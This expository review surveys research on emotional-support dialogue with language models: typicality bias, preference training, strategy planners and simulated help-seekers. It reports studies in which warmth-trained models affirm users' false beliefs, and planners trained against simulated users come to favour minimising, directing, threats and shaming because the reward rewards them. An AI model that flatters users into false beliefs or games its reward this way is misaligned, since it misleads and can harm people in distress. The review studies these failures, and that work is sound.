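If two replies are equally good, only the first part matters. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, so the reply that was already more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other. Typicality therefore acts as a tiebreaker, and it has the most influence where many answers are equally good, as is often the case in emotional support.

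*Verbalized Sampling* tests the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured typicality with two base models, which gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 for α. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. At a *β* of 0.25, training would raise that factor to the fourth power, making it about 4 to 5.

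The estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured them with the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For a long reply, the same preference corresponds to a much smaller α in the formula. This problem doesn't affect the odds, but they don't show that familiarity is the cause. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, which would make them more helpful at the same level of correctness.

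A second check, by Zhang and colleagues, gave a similar result. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and compared the probabilities that five base models assigned to the two answers. The preferred answer was more probable in roughly 52–62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The effect is small but appeared with every model and dataset, including the one that GPT-4 labelled.

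None of these datasets is about emotional support, and typicality alone would not predict which support strategies models use. Self-disclosure is common in Reddit comments, so it would probably be typical for a base model trained on many of them, yet the three models in the first Reddit study never used it. Something else must have outweighed typicality, such as training models not to claim a human past.

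Other research supports, with some limits, the general claim that training after pretraining reduces variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models should have chosen evenly among several options but gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the odds in favour of that option were more than a million to one, too high for any permitted temperature setting to undo. The researchers trace this to training on instructions, which is broader than training on raters' choices.

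*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more or less varied than the human data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either error. The paper accepts earlier evidence that preference optimisation reduces variety.

### Strategies before and after preference training

The most direct evidence on emotional support comes from comparing one model at two stages of training. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied the moves people use to check that they understand each other. In 100 ESConv conversations, they had two versions of the open model Mistral write each supporter message in place of the human. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had DPO. GPT-4 then labelled the messages.

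The table gives the percentage of messages with each label, with 95% margins of error.

| Move | Human supporters | Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 ± 4.4 | 20.0 ± 3.1 | 16.0 ± 2.7 |
| Acknowledgement only ("I understand") | 12.9 ± 3.7 | 12.1 ± 3.4 | 19.1 ± 4.1 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1 ± 1.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.8 |

After preference training, the model used more acknowledgements and asked fewer follow-up questions, as expected. The increase in acknowledgements is probably real, but the decrease in follow-up questions is only borderline statistically significant.

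Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation erodes these moves. On ESConv, though, the three moves together rose from 32.6% to 36.0% of messages, and the mix of moves changed more than the total. Agreement between the model and the human supporters on when to use each move fell, but by less than the margins of error.

The remaining messages, about two thirds of the total, aren't labeled by strategy. They could contain reassurance, advice or anything else, so the experiment can't show whether preference training made the model reassure more. It also covers only one model, from 2023.

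The same study found a larger difference between two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-instruct asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of its messages, about as often as people, while the chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8% and GPT-4 in 12.3%. Training for chat may have reduced the number of questions, but the models may also differ in other ways.

A newer experiment on motivational interviewing shows how preferences can change a counsellor's whole approach. Chen and colleagues studied moments when a client argues against changing, for instance by saying that everyone they know drinks more. A counsellor can fail by arguing with the client or by dropping the subject of change, which the researchers call confrontation and capitulation. A good reply respects the client's view and keeps the subject open.

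Chen and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of Qwen and one of Llama. The training pairs came in two sets with the same preferred replies. The rejected replies were confrontational in one set and capitulating in the other. A judge model from a different family then compared each trained model with its original on 142 new moments.

Penalising confrontation made all three models less likely to keep the conversation focused on change in every training run, but made only two of them better at respecting the client's position. Penalising capitulation had almost no effect because the models rarely capitulated to begin with (3–8.5% of replies, compared with 24–60% for confrontation). Prompting a model to be more attuned improved its attunement without reducing its focus on change, so the reduction came from the training rather than from attunement itself.

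This result suggests that if raters who favour warmth mark down replies that push the client, a model may learn to stop pursuing change, even though no rater asked for that. But the researchers chose the pairs using a judge's scores for specific failures, not how much people liked the replies overall. The experiment therefore shows what one-sided preferences can do in counselling, but not whether ordinary raters have such preferences.

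### Warmth and agreement with the user

A preference for warm replies can affect the content of a model's replies as well as their tone. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In emotional support, a model that tries to validate a feeling can end up endorsing a false belief. A student who writes, "I'm too stupid to pass, so there's no point in a resit", needs a reply that acknowledges the discouragement without agreeing that a resit is pointless.

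In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth itself causes such errors. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies and asked the models factual and medical questions.

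The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals. The table shows the increase in percentage points.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The damage was greater when the user was sad, as people who seek support often are. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

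Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the basic increase in error rate only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The likely cause of the added errors is therefore warmth, or something closely tied to it in the rewritten replies.

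Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show that raters cause sycophancy. They suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness, but they didn't test this. Their main tests also used questions with a right answer, although they report early signs of the same problem in personal advice. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites other studies in which people preferred sycophantic models, so preference training could reinforce sycophancy.

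Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. ESConv would be a poor source of such examples, because Liu and colleagues left "challenging" out of its list of strategies.

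## Simulated help-seekers in the training of strategy planners

A *strategy planner* is a separate component that chooses a language model's next strategy. It can learn from how a whole conversation turns out, whereas raters and judge models usually compare single replies. This can take a thousand practice conversations, too many to hold with people in distress, so researchers have another language model play the help-seeker. The planner then learns which strategies work on that model, which may differ from those that work on people.

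### The training loop

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a planner called PPDPP in this way. It is a small language model that first learns from ESConv's strategy labels and then from simulated conversations. Each turn of a simulated conversation has four steps:

1. The planner reads the conversation so far and picks one of ESConv's eight strategies.
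2. A language model receives that strategy as a short instruction and writes the supporter's reply.
3. A second model, the user simulator, answers as the help-seeker.
4. A judge model decides whether the help-seeker feels worse, the same or better, or whether the problem is solved.

In the main experiments, ChatGPT writes the replies, plays the help-seeker and acts as judge. The judge answers ten times, and a program converts the four possible answers to −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 and averages them. If the average is above 0.5, the conversation ends as a success. Otherwise it continues for up to eight turns, and each turn that ends without success lowers the total reward by 0.1. Training then increases the probability of choices that led to high total rewards.

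Under these rules, a conversation can succeed while the problem remains. Nine answers of "better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, which is enough. The rules also favour speed. Suppose one conversation ends on turn 3 with an average of 0.7, and another ends on turn 6 with 0.9. Ignoring a tiny discount for delay, their total rewards are:

2 × (−0.1) + 0.7 = 0.5

5 × (−0.1) + 0.9 = 0.4

The shorter conversation receives a higher reward, although the judge rated its help-seeker as having made less progress. This may discourage questions, which often help only several turns later.

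The user simulator strongly influences the reward because the judge relies on what the help-seeker writes. The simulator's instructions give the problem, the emotion and an opening message, and ask for one short sentence at a time. They don't describe what would comfort this person, so that depends on the model's own habits. Suppose a simulated student who has failed an exam responds to reassurance with thanks but to a question with more worries. The judge will see more progress after the reassurance, and the planner will learn to reassure.

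On ESConv's 130 test cases, PPDPP succeeded in 84.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 76.9% for ChatGPT without a planner, a difference of ten conversations. A planner trained only on the human labels succeeded in 73.1%.

Deng and colleagues also had annotators compare messages from ChatGPT, the simulator, with human ones. In longer conversations, the annotators found ChatGPT's messages more natural in 36% of comparisons and less natural in 18%, with the rest tied. The simulated messages are therefore believable, but this doesn't show that a real person would react to reassurance or a question as the simulator does.

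### Four planners

Huang and colleagues measured the strategy preferences of PPDPP and three other planners. They tested each one on emotional support, price negotiation and persuading people to donate to charity, using GPT-4.1, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen-32B.

*Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRIP, which also uses reinforcement learning and trains against 40 simulated users with different personalities. TRIP uses a language model to infer what the user wants and may do next.

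*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduces GDP-Zero, a planner that needs no training. Before each reply, GDP-Zero simulates how the conversation might continue after different strategies. It runs more simulations of the promising strategies, then picks the one it has simulated most often. This search took between 16 seconds and 12 minutes per reply in the original tests.

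DPDP, described by He, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *Planning Like Human*, combines a small trained planner with a search. The planner decides alone unless its top two choices are close, in which case the search takes over.

The table shows preference bias (*B*, where lower is better) and strategy entropy (where higher is more even) for emotional support.

| Planner | *B*, GPT-4.1 | *B*, LLaMA | *B*, Qwen | Entropy, GPT-4.1 | Entropy, LLaMA | Entropy, Qwen |
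|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 2.13 |
| PPDPP | 1.61 | 1.95 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 1.62 |
| TRIP | 1.80 | 2.16 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.60 | 1.87 |
| DPDP | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 1.65 | 1.89 |

PPDPP and TRIP had a higher *B* than the plain prompt with every model, and the same was true in negotiation and persuasion. The values for TRIP are from the version with varied simulated users. Without them, its *B* with GPT-4.1 was 1.57, about the same as PPDPP's.

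GDP-Zero and DPDP had a lower *B* than the plain prompt in all six emotional-support settings, but a higher *B* in 11 of the 12 settings for the other tasks. In emotional support, entropy fell with every planner and every model, even where *B* improved.

GDP-Zero with GPT-4.1 is the most extreme case. If its entropy of 0.61 is in bits, the planner must have chosen a single strategy at least 85% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a *B* of only 1.20, because a program that ignored the conversation and chose questions 85% of the time and reassurance 15% would have a *B* of about 2.1 on ESConv's original mix of labels. GDP-Zero may have used its most common strategy mostly on turns where it matched the label, or the two measures may come from different sets of conversations. Calculating *B* requires a correct strategy for each turn, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they determined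 one.

They suggest that search preserves a balance of strategies better than reinforcement learning does. The entropy figures support this for LLaMA and Qwen, but with GPT-4.1 the search planners had the narrowest repertoires.

### Tracing the bias to the simulated user

To find out where the bias came from, Huang and colleagues changed which model wrote the supporter's replies, which played the user and which acted as judge. They tried three models in each role, which gave 27 combinations, and ran each combination with four planners on three tasks, for a total of 324 experiments.

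They compared the results using a *convergence score*, which measures how similar two mixes of strategies are. If *P* and *Q* are the mixes, *M* is their average and *H* is entropy in bits, the score is:

convergence = 1 − [ *H*(*M*) − ½(*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)) ]

The part in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they share no strategies.

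Suppose a planner reassures 80% of the time and asks questions 20% of the time with one user simulator, and does the reverse with another. The average mix is half and half, with an entropy of 1, while each separate mix has an entropy of 0.72. The score is 1 − (1 − 0.72) = 0.72, so it can be fairly high even when the planner completely reverses its mix.

In emotional support, planners paired with different models playing the help-seeker had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.3. For comparison, a planner that went from 95% reassurance to 95% questions would score 0.29, so these planners had little in common. Changing the model that wrote the supporter's replies had a smaller effect, with scores usually between 0.5 and 0.7 across the tasks.

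The judge's influence is less clear because Huang and colleagues' explanation contradicts their numbers. They write that the choice of judge matters a lot in emotional support, where progress is subjective, and less in persuasion, where a donation is easy to recognise. But they report scores of about 0.8 for emotional support and 0.4 for persuasion, which would mean that the choice matters more in persuasion.

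They conclude that user simulation is the main source of the bias. The experiment measures which role makes the most difference when one model replaces another, so it can't detect a bias that all three models share. If every judge rewarded reassurance too much, replacing one with another would change little, and the judge would seem to contribute little to the bias.

He and colleagues found separate evidence of a problem with the judge, ChatGPT. In their tests, full search solved 99.2% of simulated emotional-support conversations in an average of 2.1 turns. They call such short conversations "clearly unrealistic" and report that ChatGPT misread the help-seeker's state and ended conversations too early. These errors also enter the rewards during training.

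### Varying the simulated personalities

A planner might learn broader habits from a varied group of simulated users than from a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that PPDPP's success rate in simulated negotiations ranged from 31% to 78% depending on the user's personality, which was one reason they gave for training TRIP on many users.

Huang and colleagues tried the same remedy with all four planners. They gave the simulators *personas*, which are written descriptions based on five broad personality traits, such as extraversion, and on decision-making styles. The table shows *B* in emotional support without and with these personas.

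| Planner | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA-70B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 1.61 → 1.66 | 1.95 → 2.03 | 0.80 → 1.47 |
| TRIP | 1.57 → 1.80 | 2.00 → 2.16 | 1.14 → 1.28 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 → 2.17 | 1.42 → 1.62 | 0.58 → 0.92 |
| DPDP | 1.32 → 1.76 | 1.38 → 1.48 | 0.55 → 0.73 |

*B* rose in all twelve settings, by an average of 0.30, and in all 24 settings for the other two tasks. However, according to the caption to these results, there was no statistically significant difference between planners with and without personas.

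Bias rose with personas in all twelve settings, so the results give no sign that personas reduce it. It is less certain that personas make it worse. Twelve rises out of twelve would be very unlikely if personas had no effect and the settings were independent, but the settings share models and simulated users, and Huang and colleagues don't describe their test in detail.

The explanation for the rise is also doubtful. Huang and colleagues argue that personas make simulated users more predictable, and that reinforcement learning exploits the pattern. Their example is a rise of 0.97 for PPDPP in emotional support with GPT-4.1. But in their table PPDPP rises by only 0.05, and the 0.97 belongs to GDP-Zero, which uses search instead of reinforcement learning. Search could also exploit predictable users, but the largest increase isn't evidence that reinforcement learning does.

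Another possibility is that a written persona barely changes how a simulated user reacts to support. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) gave simulators profiles specifying traits such as resistance to help and willingness to disclose, then checked whether the simulators' messages showed those traits. Prompted models had a macro F1 of about 0.2 on psychological traits like these, little or no better than guessing.

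### Poor strategies that earn high rewards

A planner can do well in simulation and still be strongly biased. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) tested three of the planners on ESConv with simulated users, and TRIP did best, followed by PPDPP and GDP-Zero. In the main results of Huang and colleagues, TRIP was also the most biased of the three and GDP-Zero the least, with all three models. Three planners are too few to establish a link between success in simulation and bias.

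Training planners with simulated help-seekers doesn't guarantee good support. Huang and colleagues added four poor strategies to the planners' options for emotional support: minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting the person and directing them. They then tracked two planning methods over ten rounds of training, with GPT-4.1 running the simulation.

The planners used poor strategies more often as training went on, while their measured success tended to rise. Planners that directed and minimised usually succeeded more often than those that used only appropriate strategies. Similarly, in the other tasks, threats helped planners in negotiations and shaming helped them obtain donations.

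An emotional support conversation counted as successful if the simulated help-seeker felt better or had resolved the problem by the end. A simulated student might readily accept that failing an exam "isn't a big deal" and cheer up, while a real student might agree just to end the conversation. A judge model reading the transcript could wrongly score that agreement as progress.

No people took part in the experiment, so it didn't measure harm. The planners could choose these strategies only because the researchers had made them available, and ESConv's list does not include them. The experiment does show that the reward can favour strategies a competent supporter would avoid. When it does, more training on the same reward can make a planner worse.

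### How closely simulators resemble help-seekers

Research from 2026 suggests that simulated help-seekers are usually too easy to help. *PatientAct* (2026) describes prompted clients who disclose readily, accept new interpretations and resolve their problems within one session. Some researchers instruct the simulator to be "resistant", but it then resists an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive one. A planner would learn little from such a client, because its reactions don't depend on the planner's strategy.

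Simulated clients also resemble one another too closely. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents and found less variation among the simulated ones. Adding personas, larger models or extra reasoning did not remove the gap, but supplying real patients' symptom profiles reduced it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined simulated users in other tasks, comparing 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

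Heo and colleagues tried to build a more realistic help-seeker by training a simulator on Reddit conversations. Three graduate students in clinical psychology judged it against three earlier simulators on naturalness, fit to the role and psychological plausibility, and preferred it in about 70% of comparisons. The students compared the simulators only with each other, so the preferred one may still differ from real help-seekers.

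Seven supporter models scored lower on support skills with this simulator than with an easier one, and their ranking changed. Two students also rated 60 of the conversations and found a similar fall. Suggestions scored 1.6 points lower on a five-point scale, and comforting 0.9 points lower. The models repeated apologies when help-seekers resisted. They kept asking questions when help-seekers gave short answers, instead of trying validation or reflection, so a narrow repertoire can also consist of too many questions.

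In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played difficult help-seekers in live conversations with Chinese support systems. They said the systems validated repetitively, agreed too much, and gave advice after brief empathy, with too little exploration of the problem.

Yang and colleagues then built a simulator based on the counsellors' behaviour and tested 17 systems with it. Nearly all scored much lower than with an ordinary simulator. The simulator's design causes part of the drop, because each turn has a 30% chance of forcing the simulated person's mood to get worse, whatever the supporter writes.

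PPDPP's advantage also looks small with a newer simulator, which Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*. The simulator tracks both the help-seeker's emotions and their thinking about the problem. The researchers assumed that people are most open to guidance when moderately agitated and otherwise need more comfort. PPDPP scored 60.8 for overall improvement, compared with 58.9 for the base model without special training.

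A new method by Bo and colleagues scored 79.1, but it was trained on the same simulator used to test it. If the simulator's assumption about agitation is wrong for some people, a supporter trained on that simulator will learn the same mistake.

### Tests with people

In most human evaluations of planners, people read conversations rather than take part in them. Deng and colleagues had three annotators compare PPDPP with a system that prompts another language model for expert advice. The annotators preferred PPDPP's suggestions by 52% to 12% but the other system's comforting by 27% to 14%. Overall, they preferred PPDPP by 34% to 24%.

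In a similar comparison by He and colleagues on 50 dialogues, annotators preferred DPDP's trained planner to PPDPP overall, although DPDP tended to give advice where PPDPP expressed empathy. The researchers suggest that practical advice may be more useful in real counselling, but the therapists who reviewed chatbot transcripts for Scholich and colleagues criticised advice that came too soon.

A "human evaluation" of complete conversations may still not include a human help-seeker. When Zhu and colleagues tested their models, GPT-5 played the help-seeker and three annotators ranked the resulting dialogues.

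Yu and colleagues did test GDP-Zero with live users, but only on persuasion. Crowdworkers who chatted with it rated its effect on their intention to donate at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for plain ChatGPT. Their ratings for variety of strategy barely differed (3.95 for GDP-Zero and 3.83 for ChatGPT). They did not test emotional support, partly because participants might have to pretend to need it.

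That obstacle is smaller than it seems. Most of ESConv's help-seekers brought a current problem, and Liu and colleagues tested their chatbots in live conversations. Researchers could use the same design to compare a planner with plain prompting, counting the strategies each one used and asking participants how they felt afterwards.

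## Prompts, self-revision and separate strategy planners

Developers can also try to widen a model's repertoire without changing its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. They can change the prompt, have the model revise its drafts, or let another model choose the strategy. Much of this work goes back to experiments by Kang and colleagues on ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and LLaMA2-70B, which newer models have since replaced.

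### Six methods on two older models

Three of the methods rely on the model alone. In direct revision, the model receives its own draft, including the strategy it chose, and rewrites it. In revision after self-criticism, the model writes feedback on its draft before revising it. In the third, the model describes the help-seeker's state before choosing a strategy.

The other three methods bring in outside information. One uses COMET, a model of everyday cause and effect, to predict what the help-seeker may feel, want or need, and then filters out irrelevant predictions. Another puts four example conversations from ESConv in the prompt. The last uses a strategy planner, a small LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on a balanced set of ESConv's labels rather than on simulated users.

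The table shows proficiency (*Q*, higher is better) and preference bias (*B*, lower is better). ChatGPT started with no examples in its prompt and LLaMA2-70B with two.

| Method | *Q*, ChatGPT | *B*, ChatGPT | *Q*, LLaMA2-70B | *B*, LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 13.5 | 1.38 | 14.6 | 0.47 |
| Direct revision | 13.4 | 1.60 | 13.2 | 0.59 |
| Revision after self-criticism | 12.4 | 1.53 | 13.2 | 0.55 |
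| Describing the user's state | 9.6 | 1.56 | 12.7 | 0.53 |
| COMET | 12.8 | 0.95 | 14.5 | 0.51 |
| Four examples | 16.9 | 0.82 | 15.1 | 0.44 |
| Strategy planner | 21.1 | 0.36 | 21.1 | 0.36 |

All three methods that relied on the model alone raised *B*. When Kang and colleagues had ChatGPT repeatedly revise its replies, it increasingly favoured the strategies it already preferred. LLaMA2-70B's performance fell most in the exploration stage, where its F1 score, weighted by how common each strategy is, dropped from 19.1 to between 11.7 and 15.2.

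The planner's results are the same for both models because they measure the planner's choices and don't show whether the replies carried them out. Kang and colleagues found that replies generally fit the chosen strategy, but in one case the planner chose "information" and ChatGPT wrote something else.

A planner doesn't have to be a large language model. BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older models, had *B* values of 0.50 and 0.60 after the same kind of training, well below ChatGPT's 0.82 with four examples. Balanced training labels may therefore matter more than the planner's size.

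### Why examples help, and then stop helping

One example lowered ChatGPT's *B* from 1.38 to 1.00, and a second lowered it to 0.86. *B* stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 with three to seven examples, then rose to 0.89 with eight and 1.14 with sixteen. Proficiency levelled off at about 17 after the second example.

Bias rose again because ChatGPT began to overuse the catch-all label "Others". The examples may have caused this, since Kang and colleagues filled each prompt with examples of different strategies. "Others" would have appeared in about one example in eight, but it makes up only 2.6% of the test labels, so a model that copied the mix in its examples would look biased on this test.

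Kang and colleagues got similar results with various pairs of strategies in the examples, so the examples probably didn't work by showing ChatGPT the strategies it neglected. They may instead have clarified the task. Bai and colleagues point out that it often involves continuing a supporter's unfinished message.

Examples don't help every model. Two examples lowered GPT-4's *B* from 1.35 to 0.90 in Kang and colleagues' tests but raised LLaMA3-70B's *B* in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

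### How people rated the replies

Kang and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge ChatGPT's replies on three criteria developed with psychologists: whether the help-seeker would accept the reply, whether it would improve their mood, and whether it took account of their state. The researchers call the average of the three "satisfaction". In one test, the crowdworkers scored replies from 1 to 5, with scores below 3 counted as failures. In another, they compared replies from four of the methods with replies from plain ChatGPT.

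| Method | *B* | Failures (%) | Preferred to plain (%) | Plain preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 1.38 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Direct revision | 1.60 | 21.2 | – | – |
| Revision after self-criticism | 1.53 | 17.4 | 50.5 | 24.5 |
| COMET | 0.95 | – | 52.1 | 20.5 |
| Four examples | 0.82 | – | 57.2 | 18.2 |
| Strategy planner | 0.36 | 8.0 | 61.1 | 25.0 |
| Labelled strategy supplied | – | 3.8 | – | – |

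The planner halved the failure rate, which matters because a bad reply can make someone's distress worse. But with about 100 replies per method, chance could explain the difference. Even with the labelled strategy, 3.8% of replies failed, which shows that a reply can also go wrong in its wording.

The self-criticism result fits poorly with the claim that lower bias makes a better supporter. Raters preferred the revised replies to the plain ones by about two to one, even though *B* had risen and *Q* had fallen. Kang and colleagues emphasise that COMET, with a similar *Q* and a much lower *B*, did better than self-criticism. But COMET's replies beat plain ChatGPT's only slightly more often than the self-criticism replies did (52.1% against 50.5%), and raters never compared the two methods directly. The four-example prompt also had a slightly larger lead over plain ChatGPT than the planner did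 (39 points against 36), despite having more than twice the bias.

Revision changes a reply's wording as well as its strategy, and raters may have liked the new wording. They also judged one reply at a time, so they couldn't notice a model repeating the same strategy. A reassuring reply can be good on its own, but reassurance can become tiresome when every reply offers it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, raters likewise gave the models' formulaic replies higher empathy scores than the more varied human ones.

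Comparing single replies misses repetition across turns. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 322 emotional-support conversations between people and older chatbots, including GPT-4. When a chatbot used a tactic in one turn, it used it again in the next 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. The gap is partly due to the chatbots giving advice and information in most of their turns, which makes repeats likely.

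### Is it like human prejudice?

Kang and colleagues explain their results with the contact hypothesis, the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 proposal that contact between groups can reduce prejudice. The researchers call revision and reasoning "self-contact" and the other three methods "external-contact", and conclude that models, like people, can't overcome their biases by thinking alone.

The analogy is weak. Allport's hypothesis concerns contact with the group that a person is prejudiced against. The closest equivalent would be to show a model the strategies it neglects, but the choice of strategies in the examples made little difference. The planner also leaves the larger model's preferences unchanged. It makes the decision in the model's place, much as an employer might take hiring decisions away from a prejudiced manager.

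Outside help also had mixed effects. COMET slightly raised LLaMA2-70B's bias, and too many examples raised ChatGPT's. A simpler explanation is that *B* measures how far a model's choices differ from those of ESConv's supporters, so information about the supporters' choices lowers it. The planner learned from thousands of these choices, four examples show only a few, and COMET supplies none. The results for both models follow the same order.

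### Self-revision in newer models

Zhou and colleagues later tried the same two kinds of revision on smaller, newer models, using Kang and colleagues' ESConv test sets. This time, revision lowered bias. The table shows *B* from both studies.

| Model | Before revision | Direct revision | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT | 1.38 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.22 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
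| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 1.69 | 1.36 |

This effect is the reverse of the earlier conclusion, though Zhou and colleagues call it "slightly different". Thinking alone evidently doesn't always deepen a model's bias.

The models' starting points may explain the difference. Qwen and LLaMA-3.1 began close to the maximum *B* of 2.65, so almost any change in their choices would have lowered it. ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B started lower, so their *B* could rise further. Four models are too few to establish this pattern, and they also differ in size, age and prompts.

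Self-criticism lowered the newer models' bias, but their choices still scored close to random choice, which has a *Q* of about 12. Qwen's *Q* rose from 8.1 to 13.4 and LLaMA-3.1's from 7.6 to 10.9. Revision may have lowered the bias only by scattering their choices. On ExTES, where both models started almost at the maximum *B* of 3.87, *B* barely changed after revision.

### Losing track of an assigned strategy

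A planner is useful only if the answering model follows its instructions. Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) found in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* that Llama models followed instructions less reliably as conversations grew longer, drifting into general replies whatever strategy the prompt assigned.

The explanation they propose involves *attention*, the process by which a model decides how much each earlier token affects the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head divided this weight evenly, each token of the strategy instruction would receive 1/500 in a prompt of 500 tokens but only 1/3,000 in a prompt of 3,000. Real heads divide it very unevenly, but in a longer conversation the instruction still shares the total with more tokens.

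Madani and colleagues measure this with *strategy relevant attention* (SRA), the average attention that the tokens of a reply pay to the tokens of the strategy instruction:

SRA = Σ *A* / (*M* × *H* × *R* × *S*)

The sum adds up the attention *A* over all *M* layers, the *H* heads in each layer, the *R* tokens of the reply and the *S* tokens of the instruction.

Madani and colleagues' remedy is to rearrange the prompt. A standard prompt puts the strategy in the system message, the block of instructions at the start, and then gives the whole conversation as chat messages. They left only the last one, three or five messages in the chat and moved the rest into the system message, either before or after the strategy. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the assigned strategy, one of 15, according to a trained classifier.

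| Messages left in the chat | Earlier conversation | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (standard prompt) | – | 14.4 | 59.4 |
| Five | Before the strategy | 17.8 | 65.8 |
| Five | After the strategy | 20.2 | 73.6 |
| Three | Before the strategy | 29.4 | 71.1 |
| Three | After the strategy | 29.5 | 79.8 |
| One | Before the strategy | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| One | After the strategy | 71.5 | 82.1 |

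Rearranging the prompt, without retraining, made Llama 2 follow the strategy about five times as often. Llama 3 improved less because it already followed the standard prompt much better.

Attention can't fully explain these results. Across the prompts and a fine-tuned version, SRA correlated strongly with how often a model followed its strategy (0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.8 for Llama 3). But when the earlier conversation came before the strategy instead of after it, Llama 3 always attended more to the strategy, yet followed it slightly less often.

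The supporter's earlier replies may also matter. Llama 2 improved most when the chat was cut from three messages to one. This cut removed a supporter's reply, which the prompt format presents as the model's own, and left only the help-seeker's latest message. Before the cut, the model may have been continuing in the style of that reply instead of following the instruction. Removing the supporter's replies while keeping the prompt the same length would help separate this explanation from the effect of prompt length.

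Fine-tuning on replies that followed their assigned strategies worked even better, reaching 93.3% for Llama 2 and 94.0% for Llama 3 with the standard prompt. These figures may overstate the method's performance, because the classifier was trained on the same kind of artificial replies as the fine-tuned models. Two human annotators also preferred the fine-tuned Llama 2 to the prompted versions in 79% of comparisons, based on how well replies followed the strategy and how natural they were.

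None of this shows that the replies helped. Madani and colleagues assigned strategies without checking that they suited that point in the conversation, so a model could score well by following a poor instruction. More recent work treats choosing a strategy and expressing it as separate problems. *ESCA*, by Li, Luo and colleagues, pairs a planner with a component that writes a prompt to match the chosen strategy.

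### Several agents in discussion

Another approach has several copies of a model discuss the reply. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentESC*, use separate *agents*, each with its own role in the prompt. For the student with the failed exam, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. Three agents identify the student's emotion, its cause and what the student wants.
2. A search finds ten similar moments in ESConv, and three agents use them to propose strategies. Their prompts encourage variety.
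3. The model writes one reply for each proposed strategy.
4. The agents debate the replies, reconsider and vote. A judge breaks ties, and another agent polishes the winning reply.

With three proposed strategies, this procedure takes more than a dozen model calls per reply. Early in a conversation, or when the help-seeker's state isn't yet clear, the system skips it and answers directly.

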